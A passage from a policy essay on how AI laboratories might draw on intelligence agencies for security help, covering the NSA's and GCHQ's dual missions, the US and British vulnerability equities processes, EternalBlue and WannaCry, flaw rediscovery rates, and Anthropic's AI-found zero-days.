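Help that can be checked is not always useful. People who spoke to Mitch and colleagues said that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that there were too many agencies to deal with. One industry expert said the government shared too many technical details that companies could often get themselves, and too few broad assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. But a broad assessment, such as a judgement that China has made stealing model weights a priority, is harder to check than technical details.

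A government red team can offer a laboratory more time than most commercial testers. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a civilian federal agency, while the commercial tests that Mitch and colleagues reviewed typically last two or three months. They suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the testers work openly with the defenders. This would make the help easier to check, because the laboratory's defenders would see each technique as the testers used it.

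A security test by a government agency would not show a laboratory the techniques that the testers decided not to use. An NSA team with a secret way into a common operating system would probably not demonstrate it in front of a private company's employees. A laboratory could learn a lot from the weaknesses such a team found, but it should not treat a clean result as evidence that it could stop the most capable states.

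If the government vets applicants, a laboratory may learn only whether each one passed or failed. It could not then tell whether a failure was due to a real connection with a foreign intelligence service, a mistake or an official's prejudice. The laboratory can limit the damage by making the final decision itself, and by moving employees it has doubts about to work without access to the model weights instead of dismissing them.

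Sensors and classified hardware are at the bottom of the table because the secrecy that makes them useful also stops the laboratory from examining them. A sensor might search network traffic for patterns that the NSA knows from its spying. If the agency keeps the patterns secret so that foreign hackers don't learn of them and change their methods, the laboratory cannot be sure that the sensor is looking only for hackers. Classified encryption equipment has a similar problem, but the laboratory can partly remedy it by encrypting its data with its own software before passing it to the device. Somebody who knew of a backdoor in the device would then still have to break the laboratory's encryption.

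The main objection to the middle position is that help tends to get harder to check as it gets more valuable. This matters most at SL5, where a laboratory might have to choose between trusting an agency and accepting a known gap in its defences.

Checking also requires skilled staff and a standard to check against. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five sets of published security guidance. They found important measures that no detailed standard covered, including convincing decoys to catch intruders and ways to monitor what software does with the weights. If an agency advises a laboratory on one of these, outside experts will find it harder to judge the advice. More public standards would move some kinds of help up the table.

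### Would it help to separate the attackers from the defenders?

A government could instead reduce the conflict of interest itself. The Review Group recommended turning the Information Assurance Directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department, outside the intelligence chain of command. The group would have preferred to move the directorate to the Department of Homeland Security, but it expected Congress to object. It also recommended that the NSA and Cyber Command have different heads. According to emptywheel, the White House rejected separate heads before the group delivered its final report.

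The NSA then did the opposite of what the group had recommended for its defenders. In February 2016 it announced a reorganisation called NSA21, with six new directorates but no separate one for defence (NSA, 2016). The new Directorate of Operations combined the operational work of the spies and the defenders. Admiral Michael Rogers, the director, had complained of "walls of granite" between the two (*NSA reorganizing with eye on digital threats*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2016). Curtis Dukes, who ran the defensive arm, promised that its mission would continue (*NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*, CyberScoop).

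Rogers's argument was reasonable, and Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made a similar one. He said that a flaw Americans should fix at home is often a chance to spy abroad, so the same knowledge serves both jobs. But this overlap is also the conflict of interest that critics complain about. Schiff's argument is a reason for the two teams to talk to each other, but it does not follow that they should have the same boss.

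A former NSA chief, quoted by Fortune (2016), recalled that in 2000 he had needed an organisation whose commitment to defence outsiders could see. He added that the technical work of the two sides had increasingly merged since then.

In October 2019 the NSA partly changed course, creating a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger and promising to share more unclassified information (NSA, *Strengthening the Front Line*, 2019). Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director, told The Cipher Brief that the directorate was valuable because it focused exclusively on cybersecurity and had a clear mission of helping others defend themselves. But the NSA did not restore the earlier separation between spying and defence. It said it would unify foreign intelligence and cyber defence, and Neuberger had previously been deputy director of operations. She reported to the director, General Paul Nakasone,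 who was also responsible for the spying.

Britain chose a compromise in 2016 when it created the NCSC inside GCHQ. The centre's experts can draw on GCHQ's secrets, but a company that trusts them is relying on GCHQ's internal rules, and on officials to follow those rules when GCHQ's security and intelligence missions conflict.

France and Germany went further and separated their cyber defenders from their intelligence services. Germany's BSI grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office and became a separate agency in 1991, so a split like the one the Review Group wanted is possible. Both countries have joint centres where the defenders and the intelligence services exchange information.

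Separating the defenders from the spies would probably lose some expertise. The Review Group accepted that people learn from both breaking into systems and protecting them, and it insisted that the two sides keep working together. But if they worked in different agencies, the spies could decide which flaws to mention to the defenders, so the conflict of interest would continue between the agencies. The main benefit would be a head of defence whose career did not depend on successful spying, and who could complain to ministers if the spies withheld too much.

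There is no good public evidence on how much this separation weakens protection. Nobody has shown that French or German companies are worse protected because their defenders work in separate agencies, and this would be hard to show because countries differ in many other ways. A formal separation may also be less complete in practice. Britain's AI Security Institute is outside GCHQ, but it works with the NCSC, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

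### RAND's models for enforcing AI security

A different remedy is to let the NSA help test laboratories while somebody else judges the results. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They sketched three similar systems for AI laboratories and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Model | Who is in charge | Who tests or audits | Expected security |
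|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A Commerce Department institute with new legal powers | The institute; NSA or CISA red teams | High |
| Approval for federal use | The office that approves cloud services for the government | Accredited private assessors | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and experts | Private auditors | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each laboratory | Whoever the laboratory chooses | Low |

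The ratings are the researchers' own judgement. The mandatory model would burden laboratories the most, while the fourth would impose no burden.

Under the mandatory model, a laboratory that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model would need a security plan designed to withstand attacks by states. It would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Government teams would try to break in and would send their findings to the Commerce institute, which could order repairs and eventually fine the laboratory or halt its training.

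This arrangement would partly address the conflict of interest, because the NSA could contribute its skill without deciding what the laboratory had to do. But the NSA could still keep its best techniques out of the tests, and the laboratory would lose the right to refuse testing. The mandatory standards would also generally aim for SL3 or SL4, so they would not settle who should help with SL5.

The industry model keeps the government further away, since government officials would attend without a vote. But laboratories could decline to join. Mitch and colleagues found that industry-led systems, such as the one that secures the North American power grid, still depend on powers the government has authorised. AI developers have no comparable arrangement.

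The Trump administration has combined the roles that this approach would separate. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary system for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Developers are asked to share these models with the government before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that nobody outside could catch a mistake. It proposed bringing in research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. These centres do not need the developers' money but depend on contracts with the Defense Department, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting pressure from the department.

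### Private firms and former spies

A laboratory can also hire this expertise privately, because many security firms employ former intelligence staff. Two former NSA employees founded Synack, an American firm that tests companies' defences, and a veteran of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, co-founded the security company Check Point.

Private suppliers have advantages over government agencies. A laboratory can write a contract that limits what the testers see, sue the supplier if it breaks the contract, and hire a second firm to check the first one's work. The supplier has no legal power over the laboratory, and its reputation depends on protecting customers, although it may also have customers in government.

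Former agency staff are not allowed to use classified techniques in later jobs, and the rest of their knowledge goes out of date, so they may be better at designing sound defences than at identifying current attackers.

These firms are not fully independent of the state either. Many need security clearances for part of their business, and the government can withdraw those clearances. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at the security firm SentinelOne. The firm employed Chris Krebs, whom Trump had dismissed as head of CISA in 2020 after Krebs rejected his claims about the election. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne about a week later. A supplier that relies on clearances might hesitate to support a laboratory in a dispute with the government.

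The best-known former official at an AI laboratory is Nakasone, who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command until February 2024. That June, OpenAI appointed him to its board and the board's safety and security committee. Snowden responded by urging people never to trust OpenAI.

There is no public evidence that the appointment gave the NSA access to OpenAI's models or customer data. The appointment did give the board someone who knows what a capable state can do and can tell when managers are underestimating it. His duty as a director is to OpenAI, but he must still protect the secrets he learned in government, so the other directors may have to take some of his warnings on trust.

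The appointment is also harder to defend to foreign customers than a consultancy contract would be. A board member helps oversee the whole company, so customers may reasonably ask about his influence even if he has done nothing wrong. A laboratory that mainly wants the expertise could get much of it by hiring former officials into its security team, where engineers can test their advice.

### Could CISA or CAISSI replace the NSA?

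American laboratories that want help from a government body that does not spy can turn mainly to CISA or to CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST. Both have had difficulties.

CISA lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, in the first half of 2025. Bhakta (2026) reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the losses included members of the red teams that simulate attacks. Organisations that used to ask the agency for help have turned to consultants and industry alliances, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*.

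The administration is now rebuilding what it cut. CISA has added more than 200 people to critical roles and expects to add over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Yet ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports that the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would reduce CISA's funding by about $700 million and eliminate around 900 jobs. It is difficult to plan a long partnership with an agency whose staffing and funding are so uncertain.

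Before the cuts, CISA had roughly as many people as the NSA's defensive arm had in 2016, and it could rebuild its red teams with enough money and time. But it does not collect foreign intelligence, so it would still depend on the NSA for the most secret warnings. CISA could usefully act as an intermediary. A laboratory could receive the NSA's information through CISA and report back to CISA, which would limit what the NSA learned about the laboratory's network.

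CAISI is much smaller, and it mainly tests models rather than the networks that protect them. It reportedly has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Its main weakness is that nobody has to follow its advice. Transformer reported that the centre tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models shortly before the government blocked access to them, but that its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

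Britain's institute has more than three times the staff of the American centre. Transformer also reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. This is a rough measure, since the American centre may have reported problems privately.

More money would help. A bill in Congress would double the centre's budget to $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even then, the centre would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

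Money would not fix the centre's growing secrecy. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported. A civilian tester's help is easier to check than a spy agency's in large part because the tester publishes its methods and results. In October the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

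Neither body could replace the NSA at SL5 today. Below that level, a laboratory that wants to keep the NSA at a distance could rely mostly on private firms, as long as it still reads the agency's published warnings and accepts specific warnings through CISA or the FBI.

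## Whether agencies disclose the software flaws they find

Those who argue for distance assume that dual-mission agencies keep important flaws secret, and the agencies admit that they do. When GCHQ (2018) published its rules on disclosure, it acknowledged that it keeps some of the flaws it discovers secret because it thinks this serves Britain's security better. The disagreement is about how many flaws the agencies keep secret, how dangerous those flaws are and how long they stay secret. A laboratory that knew the answers could judge how much it means when an agency raises no objection to a product.

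### How the United States decides

The NSA's director used to decide alone whether to disclose a software flaw. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Columbia University researcher Jason Healey (2016) dates the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to 2010, when a new policy gave other departments a say. A former White House official told him that the process then lay dormant while the NSA continued its own reviews. President Obama revived it in January 2014 and put the National Security Council in charge. The Trump administration published the current charter in November 2017, after a leak of NSA hacking tools had led to demands for more openness (Dark Reading, 2017).

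The process works as follows:

1. An agency finds a flaw in hardware or software. If the agency found it after 16 February 2010 and neither the maker nor the public knows about it, the agency sends a description to the VEP's secretariat, which the NSA runs. It also recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day.
3. Members have five business days to say whether the decision affects their work and whether they agree with the recommendation.
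4. Members who disagree have seven business days to reach a compromise with the agency that found the flaw. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.
5. The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by a vote. An agency that loses has five business days to contest the result, which sends the case up through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days if possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

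The deadlines speed up the process, but the charter doesn't limit how many years in a row the board can keep the same flaw secret. The board reviews each withheld flaw once a year, unless the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting it, in which case members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. Four carry out or oversee hacking: the Defense Department (which includes the NSA), the Justice Department (which includes the FBI), the CIA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Healey counts Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security as mainly defensive. The other two members are the State Department and the White House budget office. Neither side has a built-in majority, but the public cannot tell how often one side outvotes the other. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden made this complaint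 to the journalist Kim Zetter, who quotes the aide in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

The criteria for disclosure are sensible but hard to apply. In 2014 Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published nine questions for officials to ask. They include how much critical infrastructure uses the flawed product, how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, how badly the agencies need the intelligence, and whether they could get it another way. The 2017 charter keeps the substance of these questions and adds the harm to relations with industry and other countries if it came out that the government had known about the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even software makers struggle to estimate such risks, because they do not know where other companies have embedded their code.

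The board also has options between telling the maker and telling nobody. It can restrict how agencies use the flaw, inform only selected organisations, or circulate a way to reduce the risk without describing the flaw.

### What never reaches the board

The most important exceptions are for flaws an agency gets from someone else. An agency can leave a flaw out of the review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. It must still report the exclusion to the board's chair, and every board member learns how many flaws each agency has excluded.

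The exception for purchases is especially worrying because the flaws that skip the review include those that other buyers are most likely to have already. Zetter points out that a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid an outside company to get into the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details, but Healey thought the FBI should have told Apple.

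The exception for foreign partners is easier to justify, because allies would share less if the American government could publish whatever they sent. But it also lets an American agency use a flaw from an ally without any American department weighing the risk to American companies.

The charter also excludes products that never had any security and weaknesses caused by poor configuration. An agency that noticed a badly configured server at a laboratory would therefore have no duty under the VEP to consider disclosing it.

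Congress has put very little of this into law. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a classified report each year, with a public appendix. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it chooses which flaws to submit for review must report the change to the congressional intelligence committees. The rest is policy, which a president can change. Healey told Zetter he could easily imagine the second Trump administration reversing the presumption, so that agencies kept flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

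### Britain leaves the decision to GCHQ

GCHQ also says that it discloses flaws by default. It keeps a flaw secret only if there is a "clear and overriding" benefit to national security, according to Tech Monitor. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers the flaw first, and then an Equity Board does. Harder cases go to an oversight committee under the chief executive of the NCSC, and exceptional ones can go to GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary. The table compares the two systems.

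| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the process | National Security Council, with the NSA as secretariat | GCHQ |
| Who decides | Ten departments and agencies | Mainly intelligence staff, with other departments as required |
| Who chairs the board | A White House official | A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC |
| Review of flaws kept secret | Every year | Within twelve months |
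| Outside scrutiny | Congressional intelligence committees | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |

The British process differs mainly in that most of its decision-makers work in intelligence. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* objected to this on behalf of a group of technology companies, and complained that GCHQ had not named the other departments that might attend. American defenders have a few votes among ten, whereas Britain puts its head of cyber defence near the top of the process, although that person, the head of the NCSC, is also a GCHQ official.

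Britain's outside scrutiny is stronger in one respect. In 2018, GCHQ invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers, to examine the process, according to IPCO. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* records that an inspection team watched the Equity Board at work the following year. This gave outsiders a chance to see whether officials took the presumption of disclosure seriously. The public still cannot check, because GCHQ does not publish a regular count of the flaws it keeps.

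Under the British process, GCHQ does not review flaws that a partner has already put through a similar process, or flaws in products that their makers no longer support. Together with the American exception for foreign partners, the first exception could allow a flaw to pass between allies with only one country considering the harm it might do.

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, called it naive to say that agencies should disclose every flaw they find. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he also raised the main drawback of splitting the defenders from the spies, which is that the defenders would be less likely to hear about the flaws the spies find. However, a law could require the spies to report them.

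Under the rules, a laboratory that finds a flaw can report it to the NCSC without giving GCHQ a new way to attack other systems. Townsend wrote in SecurityWeek that the centre has promised to exempt flaws reported by outsiders from the equities process and to disclose them.

### Ninety-one percent of what?

NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015) gave the best-known statistic on American disclosure. The agency had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the remaining 9%, and the agency had withheld the others for national security reasons. About a week later, its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, gave the same percentage for the previous year alone, according to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent'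 of zero day bugs* (2015). The agency did not explain why the two periods had produced the same number.

Neither version includes the total number of flaws reviewed, so the NSA could have withheld up to nine flaws if it reviewed 100, or up to 900 if it reviewed 10,000. According to Healey, a senior NSA official later said that the figure for withheld flaws also left out trivial flaws and those in outdated software.

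The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious each flaw is. Schneier (2016) pointed out in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that attackers cannot exploit every flaw, so the agency can raise its percentage by disclosing the ones it cannot use. An agency that disclosed 91 minor flaws and kept nine that give access to most of the world's servers could truthfully report that it disclosed 91%.

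The number also doesn't measure how long the agency waited, so a flaw that it exploited for years before reporting would still count as disclosed. Current and former officials said that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before telling the software makers, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2015).

The only official count came much later, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. Twenty-nine were new, and the board had considered the other ten in earlier years and kept them secret until then. The office could not say how many of the 39 the makers had fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information, although the law requires the report to include what they know. Zetter found in early 2025 that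 the office had released only this appendix, and none seems to have appeared since.

The appendix does not include the number of flaws the board kept. If the NSA's old disclosure rate of 91% applied to the whole government in 2023, the 29 new disclosures came from about 32 new cases, and the board kept about three. This rough guess fits Healey's 2016 estimate that the government was adding fewer than ten zero-days to its collection each year and held dozens in total, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that many experts assumed.

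The ten older flaws make this guess look too low. If the board usually kept about three a year, the ten it released in 2023 were more than three years' worth. That might have been an unusual year, or the board might normally keep more than the 91% figure suggests. Healey's estimate also covers only what the VEP governs, so it may miss purchased flaws. He thought the NSA had probably kept dozens a year while it made most of the decisions itself, before 2014.

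These numbers are tiny compared with the number of flaws that other people find. Researchers and companies published 10,740 in August 2026 alone, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). An American policy of disclosing everything would therefore remove only a small fraction of the flaws in a laboratory's software. But a few of the flaws that agencies keep secret, such as the NSA's best-known one, are extremely useful to an attacker.

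### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was NSA software that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files and printers. An attacker sent malformed messages that made Windows miscalculate how much memory it needed and write data past the end of the space it had set aside. This let the attacker run code with the highest privileges, without needing a password or anyone to click on anything.

Former NSA staff told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years, which puts its first use around 2012 or earlier. They described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary and said officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. The New York Times later reported that the agency had never seriously considered telling Microsoft. The VEP was dormant in the early years of this period, and there is no public record that the revived board reviewed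 the flaw.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. The first release contained 15 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Some worked against products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that companies buy to keep intruders out. Healey concluded that the NSA should almost certainly have told these manufacturers about the flaws, although it had probably not broken the letter of the president's policy. The tools dated from 2013, before the revived process began.

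In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers advertised a set of Windows tools for sale. At some point the NSA warned Microsoft. Microsoft postponed its February security updates and released a patch for the EternalBlue flaw on 14 March, without saying who had reported it. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April, 31 days after the patch.

On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files for ransom and used EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next without human help. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of England's NHS trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

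Most of the victims could have protected themselves. The security company Kaspersky found that nearly all the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before the attack. Windows XP users had no free patch until after the attack began, because Microsoft had stopped supporting XP in 2014. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, XP users would have received a patch in an ordinary update.

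NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. It spread within companies using stolen passwords, EternalBlue and a related NSA tool, so an infection on one unpatched computer could spread to patched ones. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

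The NSA did not launch either attack, and it warned Microsoft before the leak. But it gave the warning after it had lost control of the tool, and companies then had only a month to protect themselves before anyone could download it. The flaw that EternalBlue exploited would also count as disclosed in a statistic like the 91%, because the agency eventually told Microsoft about it.

The benefit is harder to judge, since the public does not know what the NSA learned in those five years. The intelligence may have prevented very damaging attacks. But the officials who decided to keep the flaw secret could see that intelligence, while the hospitals and shipping companies that bore the risk did not know a decision was being made.

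### Flaws that the agencies reported

Agencies have also disclosed valuable flaws. In May 2019 Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and credited the NCSC with reporting it. Like the EternalBlue flaw, BlueKeep could have let a program spread between computers without any action by users. Microsoft considered the threat serious enough to patch even Windows XP. By that November criminals were using the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed.

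In January 2020 the NSA reported a flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital certificates, which show who made a program or runs a website. Windows failed to check some of the mathematical values in certificates based on elliptic-curve cryptography, so an attacker could choose those values to forge a certificate and make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company. A spy agency could have made very good use of this flaw. Microsoft publicly credited the NSA with finding a flaw for the first time, and did so again in April 2021 for serious flaws in Exchange, its email server software.

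These cases show that the agencies sometimes disclose flaws that would be useful for attack. Schneier's criticism of the 91% figure might lead one to doubt this, though it does not rule it out. The cases do not show how quickly the agencies decided to disclose. Lawfare noted that GCHQ might have reported one flaw to Microsoft straight away, after using it until an opponent captured it, or after catching somebody else using it. Microsoft's credit to GCHQ would look the same in each case, so a laboratory would need the dates of discovery and first use to know how the agency had behaved. Agencies rarely publish either date.

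Claims that an agency withheld a flaw can be as hard to check as claims that it disclosed one. In April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The White House and the intelligence agencies denied it, and no document has since confirmed the report, so Heartbleed should not count as a flaw the NSA withheld.

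### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when nobody else is likely to find it. The NSA calls this NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Two studies from 2017 estimated how often people rediscover flaws, and their results differ by a factor of about three.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group that had kept records since 2002. On average, the flaws lasted 6.9 years before the public learned of them or a software change removed them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws the group held. The exploits were of the kind that governments use, but they came from only one supplier. Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that became public, so they would have missed cases where a foreign agency found the same flaw and kept it secret.

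Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris at Harvard took a different approach, counting how often two people had independently reported the same flaw. They examined more than 4,300 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption software OpenSSL, and estimated that between 15% and 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year. Their sample was much larger, but many people hunt for flaws in these products, often for a reward, and tend to look in the same places. Flaws that take an intelligence agency months to find may be rediscovered less often. Duplicates may also be missing from the records, because people often stop looking once a flaw is public.

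Small differences in an annual rate matter when a flaw stays secret for years. Suppose the chance that somebody else finds it in any one year is *p*. The chance that nobody does is 1 − *p*, and the chance that nobody does for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one rediscovery is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At RAND's rate, *p* is 0.057. The chance that nobody finds the flaw in 6.9 years is 0.943 to the power of 6.9, or about 0.67, so the chance that somebody does is about 33%. The table gives the same calculation for other periods and for a rate of 17.5%, the middle of the Harvard range.

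| Time kept secret | At 5.7% a year | At 17.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.7% | 17.5% |
| 5 years, roughly as long as EternalBlue | 25% | 62% |
| 6.9 years | 33% | 73% |

The formula assumes, not quite accurately, that the chance is the same every year and for every flaw, and that one year's result does not affect the next. Some flaws are easy to find and soon become public, so those that survive are probably harder to find than average. A new research technique can also suddenly make a class of flaws easy to find. The calculation treats every flaw as lasting 6.9 years, although some in RAND's collection lasted much less and others much longer. This makes the averages somewhat too high, because each extra year adds less to the total than the one before.

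Another problem with the 73% figure is that it combines a rate from one study with a lifetime from the other. If people found and reported 17.5% of the flaws each year, the average flaw would last less than six years, even if nothing else removed it. So the two studies probably describe different kinds of flaws, and 73% is best read as a warning about flaws that are easy to find but somehow stay secret for a long time. RAND's rate is probably more accurate for the exploits an agency would keep, although it leaves out secret rediscoveries.

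The dispute matters less for a whole collection of flaws than for a single one. If the American government held 50 zero-days, outsiders would find about three of them a year at RAND's rate and about nine at the Harvard rate. Even at RAND's rate, if the discoveries were independent, there would be a 95% chance that somebody found at least one within a year, so an agency could reasonably believe that each flaw was safe and still be wrong about at least one almost every year.

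An opponent can also learn about a flaw by watching an agency use it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using a version of an NSA tool since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked the original. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tool after observing an attack. This risk grows each time the agency uses the flaw, and neither study's rate was designed to measure it.

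Both studies also predate AI models that are good at finding flaws, and these models may raise the rate. In *After the Flood* (2026), Daniel and Healey argue that the VEP must change because of these models.

### Secret flaws in chips, firmware and cloud software

A laboratory should assume that at least one capable state has a secret way into some product it uses. It cannot tell which products are vulnerable from the published American figures, because they do not separate chips from browsers and they exclude any flaws that China, Russia and private sellers hold.

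The board's criteria favour disclosing flaws in widely used products. AI laboratories depend on specialised chips and server equipment that far fewer companies use than Windows, so the board might give less weight to a flaw in this equipment unless its members understood what the equipment was protecting. Chinese laboratories use some of the same American chips, so the flaw could also be useful for spying on them. Both factors would make the board more likely to keep the flaw secret, although no public case confirms that it has done so.

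Flaws in chips are also hard to repair. A maker can send out new software overnight, but fixing a flaw in the silicon may require a workaround that slows the chip, or have to wait for the next generation of chips. Levy gave this kind of problem as a legitimate reason for secrecy, since disclosing a flaw can sometimes make a product's users less safe, according to IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. But a chip flaw can go unnoticed for many years and then be found by several teams around the same time. Three teams independently found Meltdown, which let programs read protected memory on most Intel processors made since the mid-1990s, before it became public in January 2018.

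Firmware, the basic software built into a device, deserves at least as much suspicion. Most servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when the main processor is off. An attacker who takes over this controller can keep access even after a complete reinstallation of the operating system. In 2025 CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in widely used firmware for such controllers. Intelligence agencies have long seen firmware as a useful target. In 2015 Kaspersky described a hacking group, which most experts link to the NSA, that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen brands.

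A cloud provider can fix its software for every customer at once, so a secret flaw may not last as long there as in other software. But customers may never learn about it. Help Net Security noted that cloud providers often repair flaws without requesting an entry in the public register. A laboratory that rents its computing could ask for a contract that requires the provider to report serious flaws in the systems holding the laboratory's model weights, including flaws already fixed.

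A laboratory can prepare for secret flaws without knowing where they are. It can use the independent layers of security that RAND recommends, so that a stolen password or a single broken product does not give access to the weights. The layers should not all depend on the same chip or firmware, because one secret flaw could then defeat several of them. The laboratory can also install patches within days. Microsoft's customers had almost two months to install the patch before WannaCry, but in 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure.

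Secret flaws are also a reason to stay in contact with the agencies. Rogers told the Senate in 2014 that when the NSA withholds a flaw, it tries to reduce the risk to national security systems and other American systems in other ways. The NSA might tell a laboratory it is in touch with to switch off a certain feature, without explaining why, while the laboratory's competitors hear nothing. Nobody outside the government knows how often this happens, so a laboratory that hears nothing cannot conclude that its equipment is safe.

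## Software flaws found by AI models, and who is told first

In 2016 Healey estimated that the American government held dozens of zero-days. Ten years later Anthropic alone probably holds thousands. It finds them by using its Claude models to search open-source software. Spy agencies would value some of these flaws, so a laboratory that asks an agency for help now has something the agency might want.

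### How many flaws Anthropic holds

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can find zero-days and write programs to exploit them without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Cisco and Microsoft so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The company also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) and from *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin by disclose.io, which promotes the reporting of security flaws. The November figures come from a dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026).

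| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people had reviewed | 1,752, all apparently serious | 6,376 |
| Share of those that were real | Over 90% | 94.2% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,659 | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Fixes that Anthropic knew of | 75, for 530 serious flaws | 629 |

Maintainers, often volunteers, look after open-source projects. By November they had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. This figure understates their work, because some reports were only days old and 3,225 were sent without an outside check and may include false alarms. But the maintainers are clearly struggling, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

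The outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them. That left up to 4,147 flaws that Anthropic had good reason to think were real but had not reported. It blames limited capacity. Some of these flaws are not zero-days, because the reviewers count a flaw as real even if somebody else has already reported it. But Anthropic also had about 28,000 candidates that nobody had reviewed or reported.

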